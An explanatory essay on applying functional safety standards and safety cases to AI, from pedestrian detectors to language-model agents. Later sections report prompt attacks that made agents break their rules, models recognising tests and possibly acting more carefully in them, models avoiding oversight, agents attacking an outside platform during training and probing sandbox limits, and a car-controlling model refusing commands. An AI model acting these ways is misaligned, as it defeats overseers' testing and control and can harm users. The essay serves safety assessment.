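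TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, such as a pedestrian emergency brake. It also covers AI that helps engineers design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, such as a light curtain that stops a robot arm when someone reaches in.

Developers classify an AI system by its usage level and its technology class. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes six usage levels. At A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At D, the AI is isolated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The technology class depends on whether developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety methods. They can do so fully for class I, partly for class II and not at all for class III.

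A pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking would be at level A1. It would not be in class I, because by Salay and Czarnecki's count only about a quarter of the verification methods in ISO 26262 suit an uninterpretable model. Whether it belongs in class II or III depends on how well other evidence can replace the methods that don't suit it.

KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, objected in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the draft scheme ignored the application's actual risk. A detector on a warehouse cart moving at walking pace could have the same level and class as one on a 40-tonne lorry. Developers therefore still need a separate risk assessment, such as the one that produces an ASIL.

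TR 5469 also classifies errors differently from the car standards. It keeps the two older categories, random hardware failures and systematic failures, and extends the measures against systematic failures to suit AI. A note refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations. An engineer outside the car industry may therefore have to record a model's errors with dark coats as a systematic failure, although the remedy is the same.

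If developers cannot show compliance with existing standards directly, they can divide the work into data acquisition, training, and the processing that produces outputs. For each stage, they choose the properties they need, the methods for achieving them and the acceptance criteria. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the draft, lists criteria for single pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets. Of these, a sequence criterion would expose a detector that misses the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames.

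Egawa and Mariani also describe three ways to protect a system from its AI component. A simple backup can take over, a supervisor can restrict the AI to safe actions, or several AI components can vote. Voting is for cases where neither a backup nor safe limits exist. The voting components should differ in their development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and other respects. Some of these differences are probably more useful than others. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, separate training data moderately reduced the correlation between errors, and different inputs reduced it much more.

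### A hydrogen forecaster at level D

Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks in a confined space, their AI system estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a confidence range. Operators can then act before the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn. If the gas reaches that concentration, a conventional controller shuts down the operation whatever the AI predicts.

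Because of this independent shutdown, the researchers place the AI at level D, where existing risk-reduction methods are sufficient. An input guard checks the sensor data before they reach the AI, and a monitor looks for readings unlike the training data. A fault in either could cause unnecessary action but could not disable the shutdown.

The AI and the shutdown system are less separate than the label suggests. Both use the same sensor readings in this design, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both. Operators who see a reassuring forecast may also delay preventive steps, which leaves the shutdown as the only barrier.

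The forecast's average error is about 1.8 times the precision of the sensors. An assessor would also want to know which leaks it forecasts worst. The test data came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel, because the researchers knew of no open dataset from a ship's tank room. A ship's layout and ventilation could therefore plausibly trigger forecast errors, but nobody has tested this yet.

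Ladkin doubts that the architecture in TR 5469 fits every AI system. That architecture consists of a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. NASA's NF-15B research aircraft does not fit this architecture. Its neural network adapted during flight and changed the commands to the aircraft to help the pilot keep control after a simulated loss of control surfaces. Ladkin's paper does not cover language models, but an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) raises a similar difficulty, because each of its actions changes the situation in which it chooses the next.

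### TS 22440, aviation and rail

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to BSI, existing cross-industry safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for companies to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German catalogue entry, states that engineers should use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. BSI adds that the series also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

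The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development, so assessors cannot yet rely on a final text.

Older standards were more restrictive. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites two tables in IEC 61508 that advise against AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above, on a scale from 1 to 4. It finds similar restrictions in EN 50128 for railway software and DO-178C for aircraft software. However, the row in IEC 61508 is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it arguably concerns software that corrects faults and not every trained model.

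Aviation has a more basic difficulty because DO-178C expects developers to trace source code to requirements, but no individual requirement corresponds to a particular weight in a neural network. According to Egawa and Mariani, aviation bodies were working by 2022 on AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying safety-related products that contain AI. WG-114, a working group of the European standards body EUROCAE, was preparing related standards and guides. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2024 and borrowed the term ODD from the car industry.

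The SOTIF method suits rail better than roads in some ways. A train follows a fixed route, and its operator can record every part of the line in every season. But people and objects on the track are harder to predict, and because trains need a long distance to stop, a camera has to detect them from much farther away.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an independent assessment. However, under Article 2, the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's laws. The type-approval rules therefore remain the main source of obligations for a driverless car.

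The requirements apply directly to some other safety components, such as AI that monitors pressure in a public water supply. The developer has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, use sufficiently representative data and monitor the system after sale. The developer also has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. An engineer who has worked with ISO 21448 would recognise most of this, although the Act does not define an acceptable number of failures.

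General-purpose models have separate rules. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make them fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers such models and draws on standards including ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Following a management standard can show that somebody is responsible for assessing the risk, but the assessor still needs evidence about the model itself.

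### What a 1% error rate can hide

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn dictated notes into medication orders. In a test on 10,000 notes, the model gets 100 wrong, or 1%. An assessor sorts the errors and finds that most involve a doctor correcting a dose, as in "ten milligrams, no, make that five".

| | Notes with a corrected dose | Other notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test notes | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
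| Errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Error rate | 60% | 0.4% | 1% |

To confirm the trigger, the developer can rewrite the 100 notes so that each gives only the final dose. If the number of errors falls from 60 to one or two, the corrections in the original notes caused most of them. This test is easier with text than with a camera, because the developer can change one phrase and leave every other word the same.

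The next question is exposure. On a ward where 8% of notes contain a corrected dose, the error rate is

0.08 × 60% + 0.92 × 0.4% ≈ 5.2%

At 500 notes a day, this means about 26 wrong orders instead of the five that the average suggests.

The assessor can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the share of future errors that will be of a type the test did not reveal. If the 100 errors include 12 types that appear only once, that share is about 12%. Even if the developer fixed every known type, the error rate would fall only to about 0.12%, or one note in 830. The estimate does not apply to the ward with more corrections, where doctors may also dictate differently in other ways.

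Unlike the car's detector, a language model may process the same note correctly once and wrongly the next time, because developers often let it choose among likely words at random. Suppose it has a 60% chance of error on every note with a corrected dose and a 0.4% chance on every other note. If the hospital runs each note three times and takes the majority answer, the overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.65%. But on notes with a corrected dose, which are the most dangerous group, the error rate rises from 60% to 65%, because each run is more likely to be wrong than right.

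### Language models and agents in safety analyses

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) applies a safety argument to a language model that controls a car in response to speech. The experiment covered two potential hazardous events with a sample of 30. Some configurations responded in a tolerable time on average, but the slowest responses were too slow. The model also sometimes refused, and poor speech recognition produced outliers. In another failure mode, the car moves sideways after a request to change speed.

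The paper acknowledges that 30 trials are too few for general conclusions. They are still enough to find defeaters for a claim that the system is safe. However, 30 trials without a failure would not show that the system is safe, because that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

These failures fit the car standards' classes fairly well. Slow responses and misheard speech are performance insufficiencies. A refusal is harder to classify, but if nobody specified when the model may refuse a driver's command, the cause is an insufficiency of specification. Refusing is also not a safe backup for a car that needs to brake.

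*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring an AI agent's behavior over a whole task, or trajectory. The measurements include the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. The paper presents these measurements as possible evidence for a functional safety analysis and does not present the framework as a safety standard.

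Measuring whole tasks avoids the problem that arose with single frames. An agent that takes an unsafe action in only 0.1% of steps would still take at least one in about 18% of its 200-step tasks, if those actions were independent. The share would be lower if the unsafe actions clustered in one kind of task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a long-running model met failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole trajectories and then restored limited access. In the terms of ISO 21448, it moved scenarios from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous) and tried to reduce their effect. The new tests cover the failures it found, so they give little information about how many others remain.

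### Safety cases from AI developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, which is close to ISO 26262's definition of safety.

Some developers had adopted parts of this idea by 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds that trigger a response plan, which its governance bodies review. The affirmative case is closer to an assurance argument, because it requires the company to explain why its actions were enough, while an alert threshold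 determines when the company should act.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".

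The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' main measures. Developers should clean the training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and keep agents in isolated environments. They should also store tamper-proof records and monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

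In Burton's categories, cleaning the data is a measure during design, and live monitoring is a measure during operation. A complete argument would also need an acceptable rate of harmful actions, a measured rate and the share of those actions that the monitor catches. OpenAI wants "high recall" from its monitoring, which is a useful aim, but an assessor could test it only if the developer specified a number for each kind of harmful action.

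The timing also differs from that in the car industry, because an AI agent with access to tools enters its operation phase before release. A car's perception model cannot injure anyone while it trains on recorded images, but an agent can affect other computers during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

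### No bounded domain and no agreed specification

A general-purpose assistant has no limit comparable to the ODD of BMW's traffic-jam system. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A kind of request that occurs once in a billion messages would arrive about 18 times a week, and a test of a million messages would almost certainly not contain it.

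A company that uses the model for one job can set narrower limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* recommends defining an ODD for AI systems for this reason. The hospital could restrict its model to dictated medication orders in one language and reject everything else. As with a car, the restriction works only if the system recognises inputs outside the limits. The developer of the underlying model cannot rely on this restriction, because other customers will use the model for other work.

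The specification is also less certain. ISO/IEC lists the lack of a specification in advance among the problems of verifying AI. People checking a pedestrian detector can at least agree afterwards whether somebody was standing in the road, but they may not agree whether a language model should have answered a medical question or refused it.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wrote scenarios that force a choice between competing values and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Some of these differences may be intended, since companies want different things from their products, but an assessor still has to decide which response was right before counting errors.

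This also weakens the distinction between kinds of insufficiency. If the specification does not define the correct answer for a case, a bad answer almost automatically counts as an insufficiency of specification. Developers can reduce the problem by writing firm requirements against a few severe outcomes, such as sending a patient's records to an outside address, and leaving less serious choices open.

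### Inputs from people looking for failures

An attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly, so their inputs do not follow the operational profile. ISO 21448 could exclude attacks because another standard covers them, but anyone can type text into a public language model, and an agent may read instructions that a stranger put on a web page.

In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou, Lin and colleagues report on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. Even at that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 97% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Similarly, nearly all the agents in the competition broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

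A thousand ordinary conversations without a failure provide almost no evidence about an attacker's chances. Developers need to measure how much effort a capable attacker needs, and repeat the measurement as attackers improve. A dark coat on the road may be so rare that the risk of a car missing it is acceptable, but once an attack is public, its frequency depends on how many people want to use it.

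Developers can still estimate how much harm a successful attack could do. An attack that lets an agent read one test file could do little harm, but if it lets the agent transfer money, the developer may have to require a person's approval, even if the attack rarely succeeded in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Road testing relies on the car behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. This is a reasonable assumption for a perception model with fixed weights, because the model responds only to the image. If a test track looks different from a street, engineers can record more realistic scenes.

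A language model may infer from a task's wording that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. People in the comparison scored 0.92.

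Developers have to consider that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Recognition alone does not prove this, but researchers have found that some models occasionally act to avoid human oversight. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests than those of 2025.

The effect on a statistical argument can be large. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. The usual calculation gives 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.1%. If the model recognised 80% of the tasks as tests and behaved more carefully in them, only 600 tasks provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit rises to 0.5%. Even 0.5% may be too low if the 600 unrecognised tasks were the easy ones. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise most of those too.

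OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express. Developers can also bring the sample closer to the operational profile by making tests from real tasks and monitoring behaviour in actual use, though monitoring finds a harmful action only after the model has attempted it.

### The dispute over safety engineering for general-purpose AI

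Supporters of safety engineering point out that other industries also had to justify new technologies before they had suitable standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses established practice to rethink safety cases for frontier AI. It limits a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A developer who follows this definition has to name the context, which discourages claims that a model is safe everywhere.

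*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that engineers need alternative safety arguments for AI because its development methods differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards. UK practice allows engineers to argue from first principles where standards are missing, but the guide recommends caution if the consequences could be severe. The guide covers safety-related applications, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses that its developer did not choose.

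Others argue that the established methods depend on knowledge that developers of general-purpose AI do not have, so a safety case could present a guess as if it were a measurement. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Ladkin notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial.

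This objection is strong against a numerical claim about all uses of a general-purpose model. Without a stable operational profile, the developer cannot calculate how often harm will occur, and the test-recognition problem makes even what the developer can measure uncertain. The objection is weaker against a claim about one deployment with limited inputs and permissions and an independent safeguard, such as the hydrogen forecaster.

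Supporters can also reply that a safety case does not have to predict every action. Restricting an agent's access to files, money and networks follows the same principle as the torque limiter on a lane-keeping assistant. But a capable agent, unlike a steering controller, might look for ways around its limits, so OpenAI's guidelines call for repeated attempts to break the isolated environments, using versions of the model from the training run itself.
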